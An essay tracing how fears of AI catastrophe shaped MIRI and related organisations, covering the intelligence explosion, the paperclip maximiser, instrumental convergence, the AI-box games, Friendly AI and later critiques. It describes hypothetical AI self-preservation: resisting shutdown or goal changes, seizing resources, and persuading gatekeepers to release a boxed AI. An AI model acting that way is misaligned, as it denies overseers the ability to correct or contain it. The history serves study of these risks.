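# How fear of AI catastrophe shaped the first organisations that set out to build or study advanced AI

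## What the founders feared, and the terms they used

People who thought that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might destroy or subjugate humanity founded several of the organisations now best known for studying or building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, started the Singularity Institute in 2000; it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Three later organisations set out to build advanced AI: DeepMind, founded in London in 2010; OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015; and Anthropic, founded in 2021 by people who had left OpenAI.

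That technology goes by two names. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) did not count the chess computer Deep Blue as a superintelligence because it was clever in only one domain. He also excluded the scientific community because nobody can hold a conversation with it. The founders worried about both technologies because they thought the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, and because they saw in it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential.

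### The intelligence explosion

The idea that the step might be short comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. He gave talks on it in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note of his reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, and citations date the resulting paper to 1964, 1965 or 1966. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and the term now covers any rapid rise in capability when AI systems improve their own design. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the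 twentieth century ended.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself. If that successor can also add 10 per cent, and every later machine does the same, ability grows without limit. If it can add only 5 per cent, and each later gain is half the one before, ability levels off about 21 per cent above the first machine's. The outcome depends on whether the machines' ability to design better successors grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems, and Good had no evidence on that point.

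Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He mentioned the danger in a subordinate clause, writing that the machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes the famous passage but stops just before that proviso, an odd omission because concern about control was more or less the reason the institute existed.

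Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up the clause that Good had passed over. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the future stop working. He objected that Good's machine would not be humanity's tool "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". He counted physical extinction among the possible results but did not consider it the most frightening.

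Vinge also thought that the obvious precautions would fail. A machine locked in a box would think perhaps a million times faster than its guards. It could do a year of thinking in about half a minute of their time, and sooner or later it would find some "helpful advice" that got it out. A machine built with strict rules would be less able than an unrestricted rival, so competition would favour the rival. But he wrote that people could still set the initial conditions, even if they could not prevent the event. Most of what the five organisations later attempted was an effort to set those conditions.

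Few people outside a small circle of futurists took this line of thought seriously. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge at or beyond "the visionary fringe", as Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) recall in their history of the field, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. They call Rees's scepticism perfectly reasonable because the early arguments had neither a formal framework nor observations to support them.

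### Runaway optimisation, step by step

The idea of an intelligence explosion concerns how fast AI might improve, not why a very capable machine would harm anyone. Yudkowsky and Bostrom attributed the danger to runaway optimisation, in which a capable system pursues a simple goal without limit, at the expense of everything the goal leaves out. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns all available matter into paperclips.

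In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines the system's goal exactly. The score is the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe, and between any two actions the system takes the one it expects to score higher. It "wants" paperclips only in this sense, which doesn't involve feelings. Forests and people score zero. People can write such a goal without malice, and Bostrom describes a well-meaning team of programmers who do so by making a big mistake.

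The mistake is harmless in a weak system. *Paperclip Maximizer*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, describes an AI that begins at roughly human ability. At that level it collects paperclips, earns money to buy them, or manufactures them. But a more intelligent system would make more paperclips, so the AI also works on increasing its own intelligence, which starts the loop Good described.

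This circle thought about how a clever program would then gain control over the physical world largely in terms of nanotechnology. Self-Aware Systems (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's firm, described the engineer Eric Drexler's design for a tabletop factory that would weigh about a kilogram, run on acetone and air, and build a copy of itself in about an hour. Nobody had made one. If someone did, and every copy kept copying itself while the raw materials lasted, one kilogram would become more than sixteen thousand tonnes in a day. Readers who doubt that such devices are possible have reason to expect the system to be less powerful, or at least to gain its power later.

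Almost any goal leads to the same subgoals. With more matter and energy, a system can make more paperclips. It would make none if somebody switched it off or reprogrammed it to make staples, so the highest-scoring plan includes staying on and protecting its goal. Yudkowsky explains why a system would protect its goal with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not now want people killed. Bostrom makes the same argument about a true friend, who also wants to go on being your friend.

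The argument that an AI would guard its goals appealed to people who hoped to build one because it applied to good goals as well as bad ones. An AI that protected its goal of making paperclips would be catastrophic, but the same tendency would make a benevolent goal a permanent safeguard. The Singularity Institute's early name for a self-improving AI that stays benevolent was Friendly AI, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* Yudkowsky tried to describe the design features it would need.

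The system therefore converts first the Earth and then, in Bostrom's words, "increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. People die in the process because the system puts the resources they live on to another use. The Singularity Institute discussed this point under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice" to distinguish it from films about resentful robots.

Limiting the goal, for example to making one million paperclips and then shutting down safely, would not necessarily prevent a catastrophe. Burden and colleagues consider a system that maximises the probability that it has met this goal. Because it can never be quite certain of its count, it keeps recounting and building better counting equipment to raise that probability a little further, until it has turned the planet into a machine for counting paperclips. A more careful instruction might avoid this, but paperclips are the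 easy case because the goal is simple to state and nobody cares about it.

### Where the paperclips came from

The earliest public mention of the paperclip example that anyone has found is Yudkowsky's, although Bostrom's 2003 paper usually gets the credit. On 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, of a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August, and it was on his website by 5 August. But academics write their papers well before they present them, so he may have drafted the passage by March. He cites Yudkowsky on other matters but doesn't credit anyone for the paperclip example.

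Yudkowsky believes the idea was his, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an older message he remembered writing. No such message has come to light. The LessWrong entry has credited the idea first to Bostrom, then to conversations between the two men, and then to Yudkowsky's mailing-list post, but the dates don't establish who originated it.

The wording is easier to compare. Yudkowsky's sentence has the goal and nothing else. Bostrom has the mechanism, in two places: one passage on how arbitrary a superintelligence's motives might be, where the machine resists every attempt to alter its goal, and another on the programmers' mistake and the conversion of the Earth. (Yudkowsky has since said that he meant the example to illustrate a different failure, in which the AI ends up with a goal that nobody gave it.)

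### The two theses underneath

The paperclip story depends on two general claims, which Bostrom (2012) gave their current names in *The superintelligent will*. The orthogonality thesis is that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals, and does not include wisdom.

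The usual objection is that a truly intelligent being would notice that paperclips are pointless. Keith Henson put it to Yudkowsky on another mailing list, SL4, in February 2004. He suggested that a machine that thought about what paperclips are for might move on to plastic ones, then to report covers, and then stop fastening paper altogether. Yudkowsky (2004) replied by asking why any of that would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. This answers Henson, who had wrongly assumed that the machine also wanted to keep papers together.

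A stronger version draws on moral internalism, the philosophical view that anyone who really grasps that an act is wrong is thereby moved, at least somewhat, not to do it. If internalism is right, a superintelligence that reasoned about morality better than humans, as Bostrom expected it could, would have some motivation to act decently. Yudkowsky denies internalism. The economist Bryan Caplan went through Yudkowsky's case point by point and was not persuaded, but he agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" (Caplan 2016).

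The stronger objection is that orthogonality establishes at most that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could exist, not how often human engineers would produce anything like one.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Omohundro had already listed several, including self-preservation, self-improvement, acquiring resources and resisting changes to one's goal. The standard objection is that the argument assumes a maximiser, a system that always seeks the highest possible expected score. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most general intelligences known, do not obviously behave like that, so general intelligence does not require it. They leave open whether a superintelligence would be a maximiser.

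This is a serious gap, because a system that does a job tolerably well and then stops has no use for the rest of the planet. The defence is that engineers may not know whether they have built that kind of system or a maximiser. Much of machine learning pushes systems towards the highest reward, and the million-paperclip case shows how a goal that sounds modest can still produce a maximiser.

### Control by a few, and the race

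The founders also feared a machine that somebody controls completely, a separate danger from runaway optimisation, in which nobody controls it. Bostrom warned in 2003 that developers might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves, or whoever had commissioned it. Such a machine would work as its developers intended. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity intend, but the two may intend different things. An AI perfectly aligned with one company's owners could leave everyone else at their mercy, and better alignment techniques would only make it more obedient to them.

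A race is a competition in which each developer takes less care for fear that another will finish first. They might all prefer that everyone slow down, but a developer that slows down alone loses. Vinge, writing about states, argued that advances in automation bring such great economic and military advantages that a law against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". A race can lead to either of the other disasters, because hurried engineers make more mistakes and the winner may have no rivals.

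The remedies for these fears conflict. Someone who mainly fears runaway optimisation will want few developers, all working slowly, while someone who mainly fears one company's control will want more of them. Each additional developer makes a race more likely.

### From a fear to a strategy

Some people who feared superhuman AI still wanted it built soon. In March 1999 Yudkowsky called humanity's likely treatment by superhuman minds a "fifty-fifty coinflip", but argued in the same discussion for creating such a mind as fast as possible. He thought delay greatly raised the chance of a devastating war, and that the coinflip was still about ten times likelier to end well than all the other routes to a happy future combined. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both it and superintelligence, whereas a superintelligence that came first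 could help with nanotechnology. He concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

Four beliefs determine what plan follows from the fear of AI catastrophe. One is about how likely failure is by default. If nearly every goal a team might plausibly write for an AI would end in disaster, the team should not switch anything on until it has a solution. If disaster would require an unusual mistake, ordinary good engineering may be enough.

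Another question is how fast AI will improve. Bostrom thought AI might go from human level to superintelligence in days. On that view, there would be no second chance to correct mistakes, and whoever got there first would settle the future for everyone. If the transition takes decades, weaker systems will fail first, in ways that people can study and correct. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this at length in 2008, with Hanson defending the gradual view.

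Another question is whether anyone can solve alignment before somebody builds AGI. People who doubt it tend to oppose capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. They may also favour building a task AGI instead of a sovereign AI. A sovereign AI is meant to act on its own judgement of humanity's long-term interests, so its designers must get its values right. A task AGI is a powerful AI limited to jobs its operators set. It depends less on its designers getting ethics right, but it gives its operators a great deal of power.

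The last belief is about who will build AGI otherwise. Someone who fears AGI can abstain if nobody else will build it, but if somebody careless will, getting there first can look like a duty. Some who thought this way came to hope for a pivotal act, a single large intervention meant to stop anyone from building a catastrophic AI. Belief in a careless rival is also the most convenient of the four for an ambitious founder, because it gives him a reason to do what he may have wanted to do anyway. Each new laboratory that acts on this belief gives the others one more rival to worry about.

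## The Singularity Institute, 2000–2013: from building AI quickly to building it safely first

Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. They wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as they could. MIRI (2024), in an account of its own history, says the founders assumed that an intelligence greater than any human's would also be more moral. If that were true, building one would carry little risk, and delay would be the greater danger.

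Safety had a place in the institute's official mission almost from the start. According to the wiki *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated purpose on tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Nor was Yudkowsky sure that superhuman minds would be kind, since in March 1999 he called their treatment of humanity a coinflip. He seems to have expected intelligence to bring morality, allowed that it might not, and thought the risk was worth taking.

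### The plan to outrun nanotechnology

Yudkowsky first wanted to prevent a catastrophe caused by nanotechnology rather than AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, through war, and AI as the best means of getting ahead of it. He defined success as the existence of at least one greater-than-human mind "with enough power to prevent catastrophe", and failure as any event that sterilised the Earth. He wanted the AI finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. These dates were his guess at the deadline, not a claim about the most likely dates. He admitted that nanotechnology might come more slowly, but thought nobody could count on having until 2020.

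The AI would begin as a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a human but able to set off an intelligence explosion by improving its own design. Yudkowsky thought this was too big a job for any single project with a realistic budget, so volunteers would write the core as open-source software, as they had written Linux. The early versions would be useful as programmers' assistants that found bugs and made software cheaper to write. Companies would build an industry on them and improve them for profit, and the project would receive the improvements. A team would then run the final version on rented supercomputers.

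He also thought about politics, mainly as an obstacle. The easiest path would have rich supporters in Silicon Valley, "no interference from politicians", and opponents of technology busy worrying about something else. He doubted that the quiet would last. If legislators did regulate AI, supporters should fight the rules or evade them, and the project might have to move to Australia or China. (The same organisation now asks governments to halt AI development.)

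Much of this plan lasted less than a year. In a note he added after founding the institute, Yudkowsky called large parts of it obsolete. He now thought that a seed AI might need far fewer resources, so a private research team could write it without the volunteers or the industry. This change left a handful of people intending to write, by themselves, a program they expected to settle humanity's future, and much of the later criticism of the institute is about that intention.

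### What *Creating Friendly AI* proposed

In June 2001 the institute published *Creating Friendly AI*, a nearly book-length attempt to explain how to make the program benevolent. Yudkowsky called an AI "Friendly" if, once it could make plans in the real world, its actions benefited humans and didn't harm them. He ruled out every method that relied on the AI staying limited or believing something false, because such a method might work for years but would then fail completely. As a precaution, he also assumed that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

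He tested that last assumption in 2002 with a role-playing game. He played an AI locked in a box, and the other player was a gatekeeper who only had to keep it there. Both gatekeepers, one in March and one in July, let him out. He has kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded them, and two volunteers are weak evidence. Still, the games gave him a reply to people who said that they personally would never open the box.

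If nobody can rely on limits, lies or force, safety has to come from the AI's goals. But the people who write the goals make mistakes, and Yudkowsky expected twenty futurists to give twenty different answers about what a Friendly AI should do. His ideal was an AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were mistaken about what that was.

To show how that could be possible, he imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side produces fewer. A Friendly traffic controller would serve the wish behind its instructions by finding out which side is safer and sending the cars there, whatever its programmers' party believed.

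The proposed design extended this to all of the AI's goals. The AI would treat its current goals as an estimate of something outside itself, roughly what its programmers were trying to convey, and would treat anything they told it as evidence. If a programmer's typing error led Yudkowsky's AI to value the wrong thing, it would trace the goal back to the error, conclude that it had no reason to keep the goal, and accept correction. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, would defend the mistaken goal.

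This is a clever answer to the problem of an AI protecting its own goals from change, but the AI must first be pointed at the right thing outside itself. Somebody must define "what the programmers were trying to convey" in code, and a system with a faulty definition would correct itself just as thoroughly towards the wrong target.

Yudkowsky did consider the objection that an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, would turn the Solar System into computers and kill everyone on the way. He replied that the story is alarming because everyone who hears it knows that this would be unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood what they know could make the same judgement. That is true, but the AI would also have to care about the judgement, which Yudkowsky had not yet fully understood.

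### The premise that failed

He described how he came to see it in a series of essays he wrote in 2008, after several years of being embarrassed about the subject. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* revisits an argument he had made as a teenager in 1997. He had argued that one may as well build a superintelligence whether or not moral truth exists. If it exists, the AI would probably discover it and act on it. If it doesn't, nothing matters, and a world in which the AI kills everyone would be no worse than this one.

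Both halves of the argument fail. A machine could discover a moral truth and still not act on it, as the orthogonality thesis implies. And if morality depends on what people care about rather than existing independently of them, people's deaths would still matter, because people care whether they die.

By 2001 Yudkowsky had moved away from this argument but kept the plan it supported. As he recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he then regarded Friendliness as a precaution, which meant choosing a design known to be Friendly over one that might not be. He was unsure whether a superintelligence that turned everything into paperclips was even possible.

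Yudkowsky also still imagined an AI as something like a person. In 2002 a reader, Emil Gilliam, pointed out that Yudkowsky's account of how an AI would think closely resembled his account of how humans think. Yudkowsky answered that engineers couldn't build a completely alien mind because they wouldn't understand it. He later dismissed this answer as an excuse and compared it to a belief that flying machines need feathers.

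A science-fiction story that he never finished finally changed his mind. In it, a mindless physical effect makes a particular outcome happen, and therefore also makes whatever has to come before it happen. He had been thinking of human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, but when he compared them with this effect, he saw that each of the three was what he called an optimisation process, one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

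The wording matters because it doesn't suggest a person. When people hear that a machine has a goal, they tend to imagine someone who might reflect on the goal, grow wiser, or notice that the programmers had meant something else. Nobody would expect that of a physical effect that forces an outcome. If an AI was fundamentally the same kind of thing, it would steer the world toward whatever goal it had, and more intelligence would only make it better at doing so.

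Yudkowsky then re-examined his 1997 design. He concluded that, insofar as it was coherent enough to do anything, it would have killed everyone and filled the reachable universe with general-purpose tools, such as "computers without programs to run". The likely reason is that he had designed the AI to search for the right goal and, in the meantime, to collect whatever would be useful for any goal. It would never have found the right goal, so it would have kept collecting.

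### Why speed became a danger

While Yudkowsky believed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, he could fail only if superintelligence arrived too late, and a rival's success would have been almost as good as his own. Once he gave up that belief, he could expect a superintelligence to be good only if someone had first worked out what goal to give it and how to make it keep that goal. Nobody knew how long that research would take. Building AI faster would not speed up the research, and would only cause an AI with a bad goal to start running sooner.

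In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he finally understood he "was not being graded on a curve". Even the most careful project in the world could kill everyone if it wasn't careful enough. So he decided to stop and to say that he was not ready to write code. He wrote that he lost status by doing this, because AGI researchers respected people who had a program, or who at least said they would start one once they had funding.

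The rule he adopted was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe". That is stricter than his discovery warrants. He had learned that intelligence does not guarantee morality, but this gave him no reason to think that nanotechnology was less dangerous than before or that other developers would wait for him, and those two concerns were why he had been hurrying. When delay is also dangerous, a developer can't wait for certainty that it is safe to proceed.

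Yudkowsky's reply was mostly about psychology. He suggested that AGI researchers bring up their rivals because being beaten feels real to them, while making a mistake that kills six billion people doesn't. He had talked the same way himself. He may well have been right about the researchers, but losing to a rival and making a fatal mistake can both be real risks even if researchers fear the first for bad reasons, and the two risks still need to be compared.

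Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, pressed the point in a comment under the essay. He thought that making AI Friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on making it Friendly first would probably not be the first to build it. He also thought that people working on safety without a concrete AGI design would miss important things. Another reader replied that there is no point in building AGI sooner unless you know that your plan will lead to a good outcome. Neither persuaded the other, and Legg and Yudkowsky each went on to run their organisation according to their own view.

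Accounts of this reversal give different dates, partly because they date different events. Yudkowsky put his own realisation in late 2002, but warned that he was no longer sure of the order of events or even the years. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby's index to the essays, spreads the process over 2000 to 2003 and places the final break in 2003. MIRI says that the institute itself also turned to the alignment problem around 2003, the year it cancelled Flare, a programming language it had been developing for AI. Summaries that give 2005 probably refer to the institute's move from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February of that year.

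One reader remembered most of the change as happening about a year before Yudkowsky said it did, and recalled feeling "intense relief" when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared. This fits the documents, which show that in 2001 Yudkowsky already took the problem seriously enough to write a book about it. He later came to believe that failure was the normal result.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky set out what an AI's goal should be in a May 2004 paper, which he first called *Collective Volition* and then *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. It describes a sovereign AI and is probably the most ambitious proposal anyone at the institute made.

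The paper begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B, so giving him what he asked for would leave him without the diamond. To find out what Fred wants, one has to ask which box he would choose if he knew what was in them.

Extrapolating someone's volition means doing this on a much larger scale. The AI would model what a person would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the person they wished to be. It would then do the same for all of humanity, allowing for how people change one another's minds when they live and argue together. It would act only where the extrapolated wishes agreed, or "cohered", as Yudkowsky put it. He also wanted it to take less agreement to block an action than to approve one.

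Yudkowsky expected trouble at each stage and named three kinds. "Spread" is the AI's uncertainty about which way a person's wishes would develop. "Muddle" is conflict among the wishes. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. A very distant result is worrying even if it is correct, because it would seem foreign to the people it is supposed to serve.

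Yudkowsky meant the AI to follow this procedure only as a first step, which he called an "initial dynamic". The procedure would decide what came next, which might be quite different. He also discussed a Last Judge, a person who could look at the outcome in advance and veto it, but not change it.

Yudkowsky made the procedure so indirect because he didn't trust anyone's present morality, including his own. If slaveholders had built a superintelligence and written their values into it, they would have made slavery permanent. People who did the same with today's values would make today's mistakes permanent, without knowing which ones they were. He also wanted to remove any motive to fight over who built the AI, by having it serve everyone's wishes no matter who did.

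Some people found this high-handed, because a small group that decides to implement everyone's considered wishes is still making that decision for everyone. In a comment on his essay *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky answered that a man who divides a pie fairly is not on the same moral level as one who takes all of it, even if both are doing what they want. He compared the objection to calling George Washington a tyrant for getting his way.

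The comparison helps answer the charge of selfishness, but not the more practical problem that extrapolating people's wishes is difficult and the result depends on who does it. Two people might converge if they learned the facts in one order and diverge if they learned them in another. Somebody has to choose the order, how far to extrapolate, and how much agreement is enough, and the programmers would make those choices before humanity's wishes had any influence. People's extrapolated wishes also might not agree on much, and nobody had any idea how to compute them. Yudkowsky knew this and presented the paper as an account of what to aim at. He told readers to expect it to go out of date within weeks.

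### "Someone" is us

After the reversal, the institute still planned to build advanced AI, but it changed the order of work. In April 2003 Yudkowsky wrote to the SL4 mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers. He had considered other routes, and in December 2002 he said that he would gladly hand over his ideas for enhancing human intelligence to anyone with at least $100 million a year to spend on them, but nobody was offering, and computers kept getting faster. For comparison, the first fundraising drive backed by the investor Peter Thiel, in the winter of 2005–2006, matched donations up to a total of $100,000.

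In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky still described his job as working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building one. He summed up his reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director that year, wrote in 2013 that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI "or at least, a functional equivalent" building it. Yudkowsky would therefore have accepted another group that took the problem equally seriously, but he did not expect to find one among existing AGI projects.

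The institute did surprisingly little that looked like building AI, given its plan. MIRI describes its main focus from about 2006 to 2012 as establishing communities concerned with existential risk and with clear thinking in general. In 2006, the institute launched the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Yudkowsky wrote several hundred essays on how to reason well, and from 2009 readers discussed them on LessWrong.

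In *The Singularity Wars*, an observer who had followed the institute since 2005 judged that the Summit made it look serious by bringing "geek heroes" on stage, even though most of them talked about other things. (The Summit also helped DeepMind's founders reach an investor.) The observer thought the rationality essays attracted clever and committed people but were a distraction from saving humanity from AI.

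Somebody familiar with the institute's old board minutes replied that the detour into rationality work had been deliberate. Essays about AI had not brought in enough people who could think sensibly about the future, so Yudkowsky set out to produce some, and the institute went back to pushing AI once he had. The observer conceded that the rationality work had been better for recruiting than he had assumed. He had found the institute by stumbling on its website, and had expected that others would too.

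In 2012 the institute spun off its rationality training as the Center for Applied Rationality and sold the Summit, along with the "Singularity" brand, to Kurzweil's Singularity University. Early in 2013 the institute renamed itself MIRI and turned to mathematical research.

The mission statement had been changing more slowly. In 2007 the goal to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" became a commitment to developing "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AGI, which still meant building one. In 2010 the aim was to develop the "theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI and otherwise to improve humanity's odds of surviving new technology, which the institute could do without building an AI itself.

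MIRI's 2013 bylaws made its retreat from building AI explicit. Its purpose was now to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", and it would do research, raise awareness and advise people. The old mission, to implement such an intelligence with humane and stable goals, came after these, with the qualifier "as necessary". Muehlhauser called the wording a compromise between himself and Yudkowsky. He hoped that MIRI would never have to build such an intelligence, but he wouldn't rule it out.

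### Whether disaster was really the default

Ben Goertzel praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in years, and he later served as the institute's director of research. He was also trying to build AGI. In October 2010 he published a blog post called *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The Scary Idea was that working towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, would very probably end the human race.

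Goertzel complained that nobody had written out the argument for this properly, so he pieced it together himself. In his reconstruction, a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could drift into something horrible. An AI that reaches a certain level may also improve itself too quickly for anyone to intervene. So an AGI without a provably safe design will probably destroy us.

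He thought the first step was plausible but irrelevant, because engineers build particular systems, teach them and watch what happens, rather than drawing minds at random. He doubted that values are as fragile as the institute supposed, since human values have changed enormously over the centuries without disaster. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, because a proof concerns a mathematical object, while the AGI would run on a physical computer in a world whose laws people only partly understand. He expected a sound theory of AI ethics to come from experiments with early, weak AGI systems.

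Yudkowsky had answered part of this two years earlier. AGI builders kept telling him that he couldn't know their project would fail, and he compared them to people who ask how you can be so sure they won't win the lottery. He argued that the target is so small that even someone who aims at it can easily miss. An engineer who gets an AI's values slightly wrong may do no better than one who never tried to get them right.

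That reply depends on the claim about fragility, for which the institute had thought experiments but no data. Goertzel's proposal has a weakness too, because lessons from weak systems help only if they still hold for strong ones and there is time to learn them. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast AI improves.

### A tool in place of an agent

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was a possible source of donations to the institute. In May 2012 he explained at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* why he would not recommend the institute. He took the risk from AI seriously but worried about the institute's proposed way of reducing it.

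Karnofsky argued that an AI built to maximise a "Friendly" goal would be extraordinarily dangerous even if brilliant people had designed it. They would be putting a new theory into practice for the first time, on a system that would act on the whole world at once, and any error in the theory or the code could be fatal. He thought it much safer to build a tool. An agent works out which action would best serve its goal and then takes it, whereas a tool shows the answer to a person, as Google Maps shows a route without driving the car. He suspected that such a tool could be very powerful, and that the institute had neglected the possibility.

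Yudkowsky replied the following month in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that people can safely follow Google Maps because they understand what a journey is and what they want from one. But if they ask a tool far more intelligent than they are for a plan to cure cancer, the plan may run to thousands of steps they can't evaluate. To warn them about side effects they would hate, the tool needs an accurate model of their preferences, and building that is most of the Friendliness problem. He added that the idea of tool AI had not been obvious to earlier AI pioneers either, so the institute could hardly be blamed for not having addressed it first.

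Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed less about the danger of untested theory than they seemed to. Yudkowsky hoped to prove that an AI would keep the same goals while rewriting itself, but said he had never expected to prove that the AI was good. People would still have to get the goals right by other means, which tends to support Karnofsky's point that a great deal could go wrong.

Yudkowsky's argument works well against a tool that makes grand plans but is weaker against modest tools that answer questions people can check, and Karnofsky could reasonably ask why one wouldn't start with those. Yudkowsky later came to prefer a task AGI to a sovereign one, which brought him closer to Karnofsky's position, although a task AGI still takes actions itself.

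Karnofsky was harsher about the organisation. He said that after more than a decade it had few results and few endorsements from accomplished people, and he thought its staff believed, on little evidence, that they were unusually rational. Muehlhauser agreed with some of this. He said that when he arrived, the institute had lacked things that any beginner's guide to running a charity recommends, such as a strategic plan and a proper donor database. He listed what he had fixed and asked donors to judge the institute by whether it was improving. This was a good answer about management, but it didn't explain why people who had neglected such basics should be the ones to build superintelligent AI. The institute's bylaws made that question somewhat less pressing.

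### Whether a small team should have tried at all

The usual defence of the plan is that nobody could have known how hard alignment would be, so it was worth trying in case alignment was easy. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argues that the plan was bad even if alignment was easy, and that people could have seen this at the time. He had been saying something similar since 2004, when he urged the institute to put more effort into publicising the dangers of AI and preparing to enhance human intelligence.

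His strongest point is that a few people working alone could never be justifiably confident that they had found every hidden problem. If they were cautious enough to admit this, they would never switch the AI on and the plan was pointless, while switching it on anyway would be reckless. The team was also relying on its own new theories in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, where confident people have a poor record.

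Dai also objects on political grounds that a successful project would have given a small group enough power to remake or destroy the world, which most people would not have agreed to if asked. He blames the plan for drawing others into the race, including DeepMind and OpenAI, and for making it harder for people who wanted to stop AI to be heard.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied, in what he called 75 per cent honest opinion and 25 per cent devil's advocacy, that nearly all of these objections apply to anybody who builds superintelligence. An international project, for example, would also improvise its philosophy, overlook hidden problems and end up with enormous power. As he understood it, the case for the plan had always been that it was terrible but every other plan was worse, so showing that it was terrible did not refute that case.

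Dai's alternative was to delay AI and use cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses who could work on the problem. Byrnes was unconvinced. Existing geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, and he saw no reason to expect new ones to behave differently. He also doubted that Demis Hassabis started DeepMind to beat the Singularity Institute, which Hassabis probably expected to fail. Yudkowsky's warnings may have drawn people into AGI, but he could have given them without planning to build anything.

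Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, questioned whether the plan had been so central. In about a decade of regular contact with MIRI's researchers, he remembered them trying to solve alignment, build a field around it, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. After rereading the old discussions, he was more inclined to agree that some people had argued for going ahead and building AI. Dai was mostly describing the years before 2013, and the tax forms and the 2011 video support his account of that period. Habryka's memories come mostly from later years.

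Another defender, replying under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, thought that Dai's dilemma left out the sensible course, which was to try to solve the problem, use the solution if the team found one, and otherwise not build. MIRI's researchers did change course when alignment proved too difficult.

But it depends on the team being able to tell that it has failed, and the institute's own history gives some reason to doubt that. By his own account, Yudkowsky held on to a design that would have killed everyone, and defended it with careful arguments, for about six years before he noticed the danger. He had no working program to switch on during that time, but a team with a finished AI and rivals close behind would have had to notice much sooner.

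## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013–2026: from mathematics to a call for a halt

By the time the institute took its new name, it had given up its conference and its rationality training. It kept working on the technical problem of giving a self-improving machine a goal and ensuring that the machine continued to pursue it. Muehlhauser thought that other groups could now do most of the outreach but that almost nobody was doing the technical work, so he focused MIRI on mathematics, partly through workshops for visiting mathematicians. MIRI dates this phase from 2013 to about 2017, and its staff also spent part of that time helping alignment research get started elsewhere.

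### Why theory came first

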